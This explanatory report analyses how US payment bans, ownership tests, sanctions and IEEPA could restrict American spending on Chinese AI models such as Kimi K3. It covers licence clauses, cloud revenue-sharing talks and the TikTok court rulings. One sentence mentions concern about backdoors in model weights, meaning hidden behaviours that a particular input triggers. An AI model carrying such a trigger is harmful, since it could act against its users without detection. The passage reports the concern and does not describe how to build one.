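# Restricting payments to Chinese companies, or ownership by them, as a way to control access to AI services

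## What can be restricted: the model, the service, the payment or the owner?

Payment and ownership restrictions are ways to control who uses artificial intelligence (AI) without restricting the models themselves. A payment restriction bans or limits payments to particular Chinese companies for AI services. An ownership restriction denies a company service, or requires the seller to get a government licence first, because of who owns or controls that company.

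In the United States, the subject covers both American payments to Chinese AI and cloud providers and purchases of American AI and cloud services by Chinese-owned customers. Interest in payments to Chinese providers rose sharply in July 2026, when Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released its Kimi K3 model. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), the model scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price than comparable American models, and within two weeks anyone could download it free.

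### How a customer reaches a model

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists mostly of numbers called weights. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights until it predicts text well. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and is a 1.56-terabyte download, according to *Kimi's Tightrope*, an article in the newsletter Interconnected. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

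Most AI customers pay for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. The model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and sellers usually charge by the million tokens. A business's software usually sends the requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for requests between programs, and the seller's computers send back the answer. Everything in the request, including any customer records the software adds, therefore reaches the computers of whoever runs the model.

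Only the developer of a closed model, or a partner it approves, can offer the model as a service, because the developer keeps the weights secret. Customers pay a subscription or API fees, and their data goes back to the company that serves the model, as Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* explains. Most of the leading American models are closed. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes for download. Most Chinese laboratories publish their weights, as Luong (2026) found in *Two Loops*, written for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Strictly, "open source" means that the code and training data are public too, but Luong notes that most models labelled "open" come with weights only. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest, Interconnected reports, that the company published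 the weights of later ones.

Cloud computing means renting someone else's computers over a network. An inference provider, or host, is a company that runs a model on its own or rented hardware and sells access to it. Hosts range from Amazon's cloud business to small specialists, and many of them may offer the same popular open-weight model. A router chooses among the hosts that offer a model and passes the customer's request to one of them. OpenRouter, an American router, handles 100 trillion tokens a month across more than 60 providers.

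### Where a rule can take hold

A government or a company that wants to limit access can act on the model, the service, the payment or the owner.

Restricting the model means limiting the publication, export or use of its weights. *Policy Approaches*, part of a 2024 report from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), lists the main forms: bans on wide distribution, export controls on the weights, and licences for firms that want access to them. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* favours other kinds of restriction, but points out that a ban cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

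A rule on the service limits who may offer access to the model but does not affect downloaded copies. The same Just Security article suggests that the government could bar American firms from hosting Chinese models, or from routing requests to APIs in China. The government could also set conditions instead of a ban. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, the White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach, but officials wary of stifling innovation stopped the idea. Rules on the model and rules on offering it as a service are both release controls, which determine whether people may publish, export, offer or use a model at all.

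A payment restriction, by contrast, forbids sending money to the model's developer, while holding and running the model may stay lawful. The rule can only apply where there is a payment or a contract. With open-weight models there was often neither, because an American host could download the weights and sell tokens without contacting the developer. Moonshot has begun to ask large hosts for commercial agreements. Interconnected writes that "with revenue comes regulability", meaning that earning money from these hosts also exposes the company to regulation.

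Finally, a restriction can depend on who owns a company, whatever the company wants to buy or sell and wherever its office is. Under a policy announced in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, refuses service to companies that are more than half owned by Chinese companies. A US government rule of November 2026 applies a related test to computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. A seller applying such a test must identify the ultimate parent, which is the company at the top of the chain of ownership.

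Two US departments hold most of the relevant powers. The Commerce Department can block dealings in information technology that it links to a foreign adversary. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls, the rules on which American technology may go to which foreign buyers. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs financial sanctions, which forbid Americans to do business with the people, companies and governments they cover.

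### What the restrictions are meant to achieve

People who favour restrictions want at least four different things, and a rule that delivers one of them may do nothing for another.

Data security is the most concrete concern. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) states in its privacy policy that it collects, processes and stores users' personal data in China. Moonshot AI also stores data there, according to its *Kimi Privacy Policy* (2026). The worry is that Chinese law can compel companies to give such data to the state. Anthropic argues that Chinese-controlled companies abroad also cannot easily resist this pressure.

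Running the weights on American hardware removes this danger, since no data flows to China, but others remain. War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy site, warns of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input can trigger and that ordinary security testing may miss. Just Security adds that a locally hosted model still repeats the Chinese Communist Party's positions on matters such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Both problems lie in the weights, so they remain regardless of who gets paid.

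Payment restrictions are best suited to denying revenue. Training a model of Kimi K3's size is very expensive, and money from American customers can help pay for the next one. This argument often appears alongside another about American income. The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) puts this year's American spending on data centres, chips and computing power at roughly $700 billion, and argues that Chinese open-weight models make that spending less likely to pay off. By Luong's figures, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens in January 2026, against $4.81 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the two had the same score on a composite index of ability. But even a rule that ended Moonshot's American income could leave American developers competing with a model that anyone can download free.

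Restrictions meant to deny capability mostly apply in the second direction, where an American company sells to a Chinese customer. They aim to keep strong models and chips from companies that might use them for the Chinese military or to catch up with American developers. Anthropic cites both concerns. It also cites distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, which lets a customer with ordinary access to a model copy some of its abilities. Unlike restrictions in the first direction, these lose the American company revenue, because it turns away paying customers.

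Export controls on chips can limit a developer's revenue as well as its capability, because it needs chips to run its models for customers as well as to train them. Cotton (2026), the Republican senator who chairs the Senate intelligence committee, urged the Commerce Secretary in a July letter to use export controls both to "deny Communist China the frontier" and to limit its ability to serve customers around the world. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, it had so little spare computing power that it temporarily stopped accepting new sign-ups. A shortage of chips can therefore limit its sales even where every customer is allowed to pay.

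Cotton's letter also asks the government to guard against "deepening dependence" on Chinese models, which is probably the hardest aim to achieve through any rule about money. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that wide adoption gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage and spreads security weaknesses into foreign systems, even without deliberate action by Beijing. A company that runs a Chinese model on its own machines may send neither data nor money to China, but it still relies on a Chinese developer for the next version.

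*Regulate, Don't Ban*, an article in Just Security, disputes that these aims justify treating Chinese models separately. It proposes that the government test every sufficiently capable model for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and admit Chinese models that pass. It argues that calling Chinese open-weight models too risky while accepting American ones uses safety as a cover for protectionism. The disagreement is partly about whether the danger comes from what a model can do or from who controls its developer, since testing the model would address only the first.

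### One start-up, four routes

Suppose an American start-up sells bookkeeping software and wants Kimi K3 to answer its customers' questions about their accounts. The start-up can get the model in four ways.

| Route | Whom the start-up pays for the model | What Moonshot receives | Where the data goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own API | Moonshot | The full price | To Moonshot |
| A large American host | The host | Whatever the host has agreed to pay | To the host |
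| A small American host | The host | Nothing | To the host |
| The start-up's own servers | Nobody | Nothing | Nowhere outside the start-up |

On the first route, it is less clear than it seems who receives the payment and where the data is stored. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026) names the provider as a Beijing company "and its affiliates", so the company that takes the payment may not be the one in Beijing. The Kimi privacy policy says that data from people who use the company's products is stored in China. Moonshot AI's *Data processing & security*, a help page for API customers, promises that the company will not train its models on their data, but does not say where that data is stored. DeepSeek's policy does not cover people who use an application that another company, such as a bookkeeping start-up, has built on DeepSeek's service. It leaves that company to tell them what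 happens to their data.

Kimi K3's licence sets different terms for large and small hosts. It requires a separate agreement with Moonshot from any company that sells access to models and has, with its affiliates, more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months. DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, has confirmed that it has a commercial agreement with Moonshot, according to a Reuters report summarised by Exploring ChatGPT, a newsletter. The start-up's contract is with the host, and it may never see the host's terms with Moonshot. In that case, it can't know how much of its bill, if any, ends up in China.

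Few hosts of Kimi K3 are probably small enough to owe nothing, since Interconnected judges that almost every cloud platform reselling models is already over the threshold. Hosts that owe nothing matter more for other models. CNAS describes the Chinese models of early 2026 as having permissive licences, which would let even the largest American host sell access without paying the developer. For those models, the second and third routes are equivalent.

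A start-up that runs a model as large as Kimi K3 on its own servers still has to buy many machines and a lot of electricity. It can instead lease the machines from a cloud company, which then collects the rent and holds the data on its hardware. Moonshot still gets neither the rent nor the data.

A customer who uses a router may be on several routes at once. On the day Moonshot published the weights, the programmer Willison (2026) found Kimi K3 on OpenRouter from seven providers, most of them charging $3 per million input tokens. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the router by default weighs price, speed and reliability, then picks at random among the providers that do well. If a request fails, the router tries another provider. The provider that earns the money and sees the data can therefore change from one conversation to the next. The start-up can take back some control by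 listing the providers it will accept or wants to avoid, and on the more expensive plans it can keep all processing inside the United States or the European Union.

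## How do Chinese developers earn money from American users, and what would a payment ban cut off?

Chinese developers earn money from Americans mainly by selling subscriptions to their apps and access to their APIs. Since July 2026, Moonshot has also sought a share of what other companies earn by hosting its Kimi K3 model. A payment ban would be meant to cut off all of this income. The amount is hard to establish because most published figures count either tokens, which may earn the developer nothing, or worldwide revenue, which includes sales to customers in China.

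### How much do Americans use Chinese models?

The most widely quoted evidence comes from the router OpenRouter. Reports in July 2026 said Chinese models handled 63% of the tokens American companies sent through it. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) attributes that number to the investment site GuruFocus, which gave it for the first week of July, and also cites a Bloomberg figure of roughly 60%. Benzinga's *Chinese AI Models Overtake US Rivals* credits the 63% to The Kobeissi Letter, a market commentator on X, and describes it as a brief peak, with a "record" share of 58% in mid-July. The two numbers probably average over different periods, since 58% could not be a record if the share had been 63% two weeks earlier. Neither article explains how the share was calculated or how American companies were identified.

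CNBC published a lower peak on 7 July. Park reports CNBC's count in *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46%*. Chinese models had 4.5% of these companies' tokens in the first half of 2025, at least 30% in every week since 8 February 2026, and 46% in the highest week. The 46% and the 63% are consistent only if the share jumped in the first days of July or if the two counts cover different customers. On either count, the Chinese share of this traffic rose from under a tenth in early 2025 to around half by the middle of 2026.

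DeepSeek accounts for a good part of the rise. Its share of all tokens on OpenRouter, from customers in every country, rose from about 9% in January to 18% in June, according to *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology*, an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review (Li, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese models together handled more than 60% of the platform's traffic by August.

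All these percentages cover only the customers of one router, OpenRouter. A company that buys only from OpenAI or Anthropic has little reason to use a router, so the Chinese share of all American AI use is almost certainly much lower. OpenRouter also cannot count the tokens that companies generate on their own machines, which by itself would make its figures understate the Chinese share.

Token counts don't show who got paid. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that the five most-used models on OpenRouter in mid-July were all Chinese and all open-weight. OpenRouter's ranking is by model, so a request adds to DeepSeek's share whether DeepSeek answers it in China or an American host answers it with downloaded weights. DeepSeek may earn nothing when the American host answers.

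Prices differ so much between models that even a count of paid tokens is a poor guide to income. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced in August that it would charge $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for its GLM-5.3-Flash model, according to Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*. Kimi K3 costs twenty times as much for input and thirty times as much for output. Asplund estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that OpenRouter's own revenue per token fell by about 60% after March 2026, as Chinese models grew from a small fraction of its usage to more than half.

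Spending data makes the shift look smaller. Ramp, an American company that manages corporate spending for more than 50,000 businesses, can see which AI vendors its customers pay. Nolan reports that among Ramp customers that bought any AI, the share paying a model-serving platform, which sells access to open-weight models, rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July. Anthropic's share was 43.5% and OpenAI's was 39.7%. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, wrote that the growth of open models had not yet noticeably reduced spending on either company.

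Ramp's index has its own gaps. It counts businesses rather than dollars, and model-serving platforms sell American open-weight models as well as Chinese ones. A company that runs a Chinese model on rented machines appears in the data only as a customer of its cloud provider. Thomson Reuters, for instance, recently moved document-review work from Anthropic's Claude to an in-house model built from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen. Such a switch can take revenue from an American developer without sending any to a Chinese one.

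One of Ramp's findings does suggest that money is going to China. Li writes that Ramp identified DeepSeek in June as one of its fastest-growing software vendors. Since DeepSeek was listed as the vendor, businesses were presumably paying it directly rather than paying an American host.

### What do the developers earn?

DeepSeek had revenue of 475 million yuan, about $71 million, in the first seven months of 2026, according to a report in The Information that Nolan summarises. That was roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025. The total covers customers worldwide, with no separate figure for Americans, so American payments to DeepSeek averaged at most about $10 million a month, and probably much less.

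Moonshot's income is larger and has grown quickly. Its annual recurring revenue, which is roughly the current month's income multiplied by twelve, passed $100 million in early March, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). By June it had reached $300 million, or about $25 million a month, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months*. Both figures date from before Kimi K3 and again cover all countries. For overseas sales, only a growth rate is available. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, told employees in an internal letter that overseas revenue had almost quadrupled since the launch of an earlier Kimi model.

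App downloads are weak evidence of the American share of revenue. The market intelligence firm Sensor Tower estimates that people downloaded the Kimi app more than 930,000 times worldwide in the week after Kimi K3's release, including about 86,000 times (about 9%) in the United States (cited in Fortune, 2026). The revenue share could be quite different, because the app is free to download and software developers who pay for the API don't need it.

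Moonshot has filed to sell shares in Hong Kong and hopes to raise $3 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). The filing is confidential for now, but a public prospectus would probably break down revenue by region, which would resolve much of the uncertainty about where the company's revenue comes from.

Even the worldwide figures are small next to what investors provide. DeepSeek's average monthly figure multiplied by twelve, plus Moonshot's June figure, comes to about $420 million a year. Moonshot raised more than $2 billion in May, and DeepSeek was seeking $7.4 billion in August. A ban on American payments in mid-2026 would have removed only a small part of the money these two companies could spend on their next models.

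The ban might do more damage through investors. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* argues that a company selling only to Chinese customers has less room to grow than one selling through the three largest American clouds. If investors value Moonshot partly on future American sales, a ban could reduce what they will pay for its shares long before those sales become large.

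### What does the Kimi K3 licence require?

Before July 2026, Moonshot AI earned nothing when an American host sold access to a Kimi model. The company is trying to change that through the licence it published with Kimi K3's weights. The licence begins by allowing anyone to use, copy, modify and sell the model, and versions derived from it, free of charge, provided they keep to five clauses.

Clause 1 of the Kimi K3 licence requires copies to carry the copyright notice and users to comply with applicable laws and regulations. If the American government outlawed some use of the model, that use would also breach the licence.

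Clause 2, which contains the payment mechanism, applies to companies in the business of "Model as a Service". This means giving outsiders access to a model's inference or fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) in a way that leaves them meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. An ordinary API qualifies. The clause excludes finished products that use the model only inside specific features, so a start-up selling bookkeeping software should fall outside it. Harvey, a legal technology company that built its Harvey Tenet model by training Kimi K3 further, probably does too. The clause also excludes services that only relay requests to models hosted by others, which seems to cover routers such as OpenRouter.

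The $20 million threshold for needing a separate agreement with Moonshot counts all the revenue a company and its affiliates earn over twelve months, including revenue unrelated to Kimi or AI. Amazon would pass the threshold on its retail sales alone, and it could not avoid the clause by hosting the model through a small subsidiary. A company above the threshold needs the agreement before it uses the model for "any commercial purpose", which covers more than hosting. The clause does not set a price for the agreement.

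Clause 3 requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. Because the $20 million is a monthly figure for one product, this revenue threshold is at least twelve times as high as the one in clause 2. Willison compared the licence with Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 and noted that the earlier one had a similar naming requirement but no payment clause.

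Clause 4 exempts two kinds of use from clauses 2 and 3. The first is internal use, which does not make the model, its outputs or its abilities available to anyone outside the company. Even the largest cloud company could run Kimi K3 for its own staff without an agreement. The second is use through Moonshot's official products or its "certified inference partners", a term the licence does not define. A partner's customers therefore don't have to negotiate with Moonshot themselves.

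Clause 5 disclaims all warranties and liability, including any warranty that the model does not infringe other people's rights. A host might care about this more than usual because American officials accuse Moonshot of copying abilities from Anthropic's Fable model. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. A large host could ask for better protection in its separate agreement.

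The threshold must leave few hosts with a real free option, because the hardware is so expensive. Some users think it leaves none. On Moonshot AI's page for Kimi K3 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, one commenter put the necessary hardware at around $1 million and concluded that no company below the threshold could serve the model. A company with $10 million or $15 million in revenue could conceivably find the money, though. The same commenter blamed the permission requirement for the lack of price competition. On the day of the release, most of the seven providers that Willison found charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A revenue share would discourage hosts from cutting their prices, because they would have less left to cover their machines. But new hosts often start at the developer's list price anyway, so prices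 from one day are weak evidence.

### The talks with American clouds

Moonshot has been asking large hosts for up to 30% of the revenue they earn from Kimi K3. Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* reported on 26 August 2026, citing three people familiar with the discussions, that these hosts include the three biggest American clouds. A deal would be the first large revenue-sharing agreement between a Chinese AI company and a major American cloud. The 30% is an opening position, and Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, stresses that it is not a published rate or a confirmed contract term.

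Smaller companies have already signed agreements. DigitalOcean has a commercial agreement, and Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT services provider, disclosed a revenue-sharing one in July. According to Exploring ChatGPT, neither company made its percentage public, and it is unclear whether DigitalOcean's agreement involves a share of revenue or a flat fee. Reuters' sources mentioned similar agreements with other small cloud platforms but did not name them.

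Moonshot and the large cloud companies both have reasons to want a deal to host Kimi K3. Analysts cited by Reuters expect few customers to run a model of this size on their own infrastructure, because of the computing costs. Most businesses will therefore need a host, and they already buy from the large clouds. Moonshot also lacks the computing power to serve everyone itself. CnTechPost reports that after Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, some business customers offered commitments worth tens of millions of dollars to get priority. A revenue share would let Moonshot earn money from computers it does not own and would find hard to buy under American export controls. The Next Web argues that if the clouds don't host Kimi K3, their customers will get it elsewhere.

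When Reuters reported on the talks, the parties had not agreed on the split, on access to data or on how to audit token counts. Moonshot needs a way to check the counts because the host would both do the counting and owe the money. But detailed records could also show Moonshot something about what customers were doing. The Next Web considers data access the term most likely to decide the talks, since business customers will want to know what a Chinese company can see before they send anything sensitive.

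The largest obstacle may be political. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist, which could make an agreement with the company illegal soon after a cloud provider had built a service around it. On 3 September China Money Network described the talks as still under way, and the companies do not appear to have announced an outcome since.

Alibaba is planning something similar. Exploring ChatGPT reports that the company wants major commercial users of its Qwen3.8 Max model to share some of the revenue they earn from it, though it had not settled on a percentage as of early August. If other Chinese developers follow, a ban on paying them would affect many more American hosts than it would have a year earlier, when hosts could sell most Chinese models without owing the developers anything.

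### What would a ban do to a $6,000 bill?

Suppose the bookkeeping start-up sends Kimi K3 one billion input tokens a month and receives 200 million output tokens. The input costs $3,000 at $3 per million tokens, and the output costs another $3,000 at $15 per million, so the monthly bill is $6,000. How much of it reaches Moonshot depends on the route. The table assumes that every host charges Moonshot's own price and that a large host has agreed to the full 30%. It leaves out the cost of hardware for a start-up that runs the model itself. The ban in the last column prohibits only payments from Americans to Moonshot, whether made directly or through someone else.

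| Route | The start-up's monthly bill for tokens | Moonshot receives now | Under a payment ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own API | $6,000 | $6,000 | $0, and the start-up has to find another route |
| A large American host | $6,000 | Up to $1,800 | $0, and the host needs new terms or has to stop |
| A small American host | $6,000 | $0 | No change |
| The start-up's own servers | None | $0 | No change |

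The sums depend heavily on the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At those prices, the same work would cost $4,000, and a 30% share would be $1,200. With GLM-5.3-Flash, bought from Z.ai, the work would cost $250. Roughly 4,200 start-ups of this size would have to buy Kimi K3 directly to match Moonshot's monthly income in June, or almost 14,000 if they all bought from large hosts that paid 30%.

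The ban has its clearest effect on the direct route, where Moonshot loses the whole $6,000. If the start-up moves to an American host, its customers' financial data also stops going to Moonshot. But people who use the free version of the Kimi app could keep sending their conversations to China, because a ban on payments wouldn't affect them.

Moonshot has to run the computers that answer the requests, so not all of the $6,000 is profit. DeepSeek reported a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, of 82.9% on its API business. If Moonshot did equally well, which is only a guess, it would keep about $5,000 when the start-up buys from it directly. The $1,800 from a large host would be nearly all profit, because the host pays for the computing, and earning it would not use any of Moonshot's scarce chips. A ban on revenue sharing would therefore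 block a way for Moonshot to grow that chip controls alone leave open.

A start-up that uses a router may not know which case it is in. OpenRouter keeps a fee of about 5%, according to Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth*, and the rest goes to the provider that handled the request. On a $6,000 bill, the fee is around $300. To comply with the ban, the router would have to stop sending American customers' requests to Moonshot, and perhaps to hosts that share revenue with it. The start-up might notice only that fewer providers were listed.

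The ban's effect also depends on which companies it covers. If it covered only Moonshot, the start-up could switch to another Chinese developer, and part of its spending would still go to China.

### Does revenue make a developer easier to regulate?

Interconnected argues that Moonshot's new licence makes the company more vulnerable to American law. It cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official who specialises in export and transaction controls. Harrell has argued that it is unclear whether courts would let the government stop a host that only downloads a model and never deals with its developer, because the download might count as an exempt transfer of information rather than a service or transaction the government can control. A signed agreement removes most of that doubt. If the Commerce Department wanted to block transactions with Moonshot, a host with a signed agreement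 could hardly deny having one. If the Treasury put Moonshot on a sanctions list, sharing revenue with the company would plainly count as doing business with it. Interconnected takes no position on whether the government should do either.

The cloud talks give this some support. The government had not blacklisted Moonshot when the talks became public, but The Next Web suggested that their outcome might depend less on the terms than on what Washington would permit. That uncertainty exists because the cloud providers need Moonshot to sign an agreement. The threat did not deter DigitalOcean, which confirmed its agreement in August, after Bessent's remarks.

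The government can therefore regulate the contract, but whether that lets it control access to the model depends on what a large host may still do with the model once it is forbidden to pay for it.

On a plain reading of the licence, the host would have to stop offering the model. Clause 2 makes the separate agreement a condition of commercial use, and a host that cannot lawfully sign one has not met that condition, even if it is willing to sign. Under Moonshot's own licence, a ban on payments alone would therefore take the model off the largest platforms, unless Moonshot signed agreements with a fee of zero. Even a free agreement would be illegal if the rule forbade all dealings with the company.

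A host could also carry on without permission and see whether Moonshot sued. Moonshot might decide not to, because it might be unable to collect damages while the ban lasted, and an American court could force it to hand over evidence about how it trained the model, at a time when American officials accuse it of distillation. Its legal position is also uncertain, because copyright may not protect weights, which an automatic process produces, and the licence does not say which country's law or courts would settle a dispute. But Moonshot could wait for the ban to end, or sue in China if the host had assets there. Large cloud companies sell software under their own licences and would probably not want to build a business on ignoring someone else's, though a smaller host with less to lose might take the chance.

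Moonshot could end the problem for its American hosts by dropping the fee and publishing a more generous licence, as it did for Kimi K2. Hosts would then need no agreement and make no payment, and the government would again face Harrell's question of whether it can forbid the use of a published model. The large host in the example would keep the $1,800 it now owes Moonshot. If competition led hosts to pass that saving on, the ban would make Kimi K3 cheaper for Americans. Moonshot would lose revenue, as intended, but American companies might use more Chinese AI.

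Whether Moonshot would give its model away depends on whether it values its reputation in the United States more than the income. According to Interconnected, openness made the company known there, where almost nobody had heard of it before developers took up its earlier open-weight models. Giving the model away would protect that reputation, but training is expensive, and a company about to sell shares to the public needs income. Moonshot could also waive the fee only for American hosts and keep charging everyone else.

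A Chinese developer could stop publishing its best weights. Alibaba has tried offering the most advanced version of Qwen only through its own cloud. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, it sold access through its own API first and promised the weights by 4 November, so for about two weeks anyone who wanted the model had to get it from Moonshot. If a developer never released a model's weights, Americans would have no free copy to use, and a payment ban would cut off their access to the paid service as well as the developer's revenue from it.

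## Which legal powers can stop spending on Chinese AI, and which have been used?

Several American laws could stop spending on Chinese AI, but by late November 2026 the federal government had used only its control over what its own agencies buy. Officials had "stopped short of restricting or taking punitive action" against Chinese AI companies, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report of 20 November. That was true of the private market, where no federal rule prevented an American business from paying Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba, but an October notice had banned DeepSeek's products from civilian agencies.

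| Power | What it can forbid | Whom it binds | Position for Chinese AI in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial sanctions | Nearly all dealings with a named company | Americans and anyone in the United States | Threatened in July, not used |
| Technology supply-chain rules | Buying or using technology linked to a foreign adversary | The same | Drafted in 2025, then dropped |
| Entity List | Sending American goods, software or technology to a named company | Anyone who handles those items, in any country | A wider listing of AI laboratories considered in 2025, then dropped |
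| Federal procurement law | Purchase and use by government agencies | Agencies and their contractors | In force against DeepSeek |
| Disclosure rule | Nothing, but companies would have to publish their use of Chinese models | American companies | Under discussion |

### What sanctions would do to a payment

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 grants the broadest power. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad. The president may then block, regulate or prohibit almost any transaction involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest (*Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, U.S. Supreme Court, 2026).

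The Treasury usually applies this power to companies by name, through its sanctions office, OFAC, which adds them to a list of "specially designated nationals". Americans must then stop dealing with a listed company and freeze any of its property they hold. Under the 50 percent rule, the same applies to companies at least half owned by listed parties.

Suppose OFAC had listed Moonshot just before the bookkeeping start-up paid its $6,000 bill. The start-up's bank would find Moonshot on the list and put the money in a frozen account. The bank could not complete the payment or return the money, and it would have to report the freeze to OFAC within ten business days. The start-up would get its money back only if OFAC issued a licence or took Moonshot off the list. A large American host would also have to freeze the $1,800 it owed Moonshot. It would have to stop performing its agreement with Moonshot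 too, because a contract counts as property.

An OFAC designation restricts more than payments. OFAC's usual terms also forbid Americans to receive services from a listed company, even free ones, so designating Moonshot would bar them from using its free Kimi app unless an exemption applied. Americans also could not sell Moonshot anything, including cloud computing. OFAC can fine a company that unknowingly breaks the rules, which gives banks a strong reason to refuse doubtful payments. It can also ease the restrictions with general licences, for example by giving hosts a few months to wind up their contracts.

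On 21 July 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent told Fox Business that the administration could impose sanctions if it found foreign models "stealing from US companies", according to *US allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The next day, the White House accused Moonshot of improperly using Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model to create Kimi K3, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026). Four months later, the Treasury had not acted on the threat.

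Sanctions require a declared emergency. According to Just Security, one idea officials floated in July was to declare a new emergency covering commercial transactions involving Chinese AI models in general. Sanctioning a single company for theft might not require a new declaration, because an order that President Obama signed in 2015 already allows sanctions for serious theft of trade secrets by computer, and later presidents have kept the emergency behind it in force. The Treasury would have to show that distillation counts as such theft, which is far from obvious when the laboratory doing it was a paying customer.

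### The exemption for information

IEEPA has exceptions that could protect much of what an AI company sells. The Congressional Research Service's *Restricting TikTok (Part I)* describes the two that matter here. The president may not restrict personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or most imports and exports of "information or informational materials", such as publications, films, photographs and news feeds. Congress broadened the second exception, often called the Berman Amendment, in 1994 to cover any format or medium. Both exceptions bar indirect restrictions as well as direct ones.

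Courts applied them in 2020, when President Trump tried to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. That September, the Commerce Department listed five kinds of business transaction that it would prohibit. The first prohibition would have removed TikTok from American app stores on 27 September. The rest, due to take effect on 12 November, included bans on internet hosting and other technical services that the app needed to run.

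In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the first prohibition on the day it was due to begin. The government had argued that it was regulating only "business-to-business economic transactions". Nichols answered that this argument "fails to grapple with IEEPA's text", as quoted in Treasury & Risk's *In 11th Hour Why a DC Judge Sided With TikTok Against Trump* (2020). The judge looked at the purpose and effect of the prohibitions, which was to reduce the number of American users, eventually to zero, and concluded that they at least indirectly regulated the exchange of informational materials.

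Three TikTok creators had meanwhile sued in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (*Marland v. Trump*, 2020), and on 30 October Judge Wendy Beetlestone blocked the November prohibitions. The court found that TikTok's short videos were "expressive and informative" and therefore within the exception (Davis Wright Tremaine, *TikTok Creators Win Injunction Halting Trump Administration TikTok Ban*, 2021). The judge called the protected area an "IEEPA-free zone", and Jeydel and Egan (2021) took the title of their article on the case from that phrase.

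Nichols also blocked the remaining prohibitions in the Washington court's second opinion, dated 7 December. According to *Another Court Loss for President’s TikTok Ban, Questions Loom About the Future*, an analysis from the law firm Wiley, he also based that ruling on the Commerce Department's failure to consider workable alternatives to a ban, as the law on administrative procedure requires.

A separate 2020 order covered WeChat, a Chinese messaging app that also handles payments. The Commerce Department's planned prohibitions included using WeChat to transfer money within the United States. O'Melveny's *Preliminary Injunctions Delay Implementation of Commerce Department Orders Targeting TikTok and WeChat* discusses the court orders that stopped the bans on both apps. The WeChat ruling, from a federal court in California, rested on the First Amendment's protection of free speech rather than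 IEEPA's exceptions. Many Chinese-speaking Americans had no real substitute for the app, and the court thought banning it probably restricted more speech than the government's security concerns justified.

Trump's next order came closer to restricting payments. Signed on 5 January 2021, it targeted transactions with eight Chinese apps, including the payment services Alipay, WeChat Pay and QQ Wallet. It gave the Commerce Department 45 days to define the forbidden transactions, but President Biden took office before the deadline and the department never defined any. In June 2021 Biden revoked this order along with the ones on TikTok and WeChat. No appeals court had decided the main questions by then, so the 2020 rulings are only preliminary decisions by trial courts.

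No court has yet applied the exemption to a language model. Published weights probably have a stronger claim to it than API answers do, because they are a fixed body of information, though a judge might still see them as a working tool, closer to software than to a book. The answers Moonshot sells through its API are text, which looks like information, but each one is generated on request. The Treasury's sanctions regulations have generally limited the exemption to material that already exists in full at the time of the deal. If a court accepted that limit, the government could block payments for Moonshot's API more easily than downloads of the weights.

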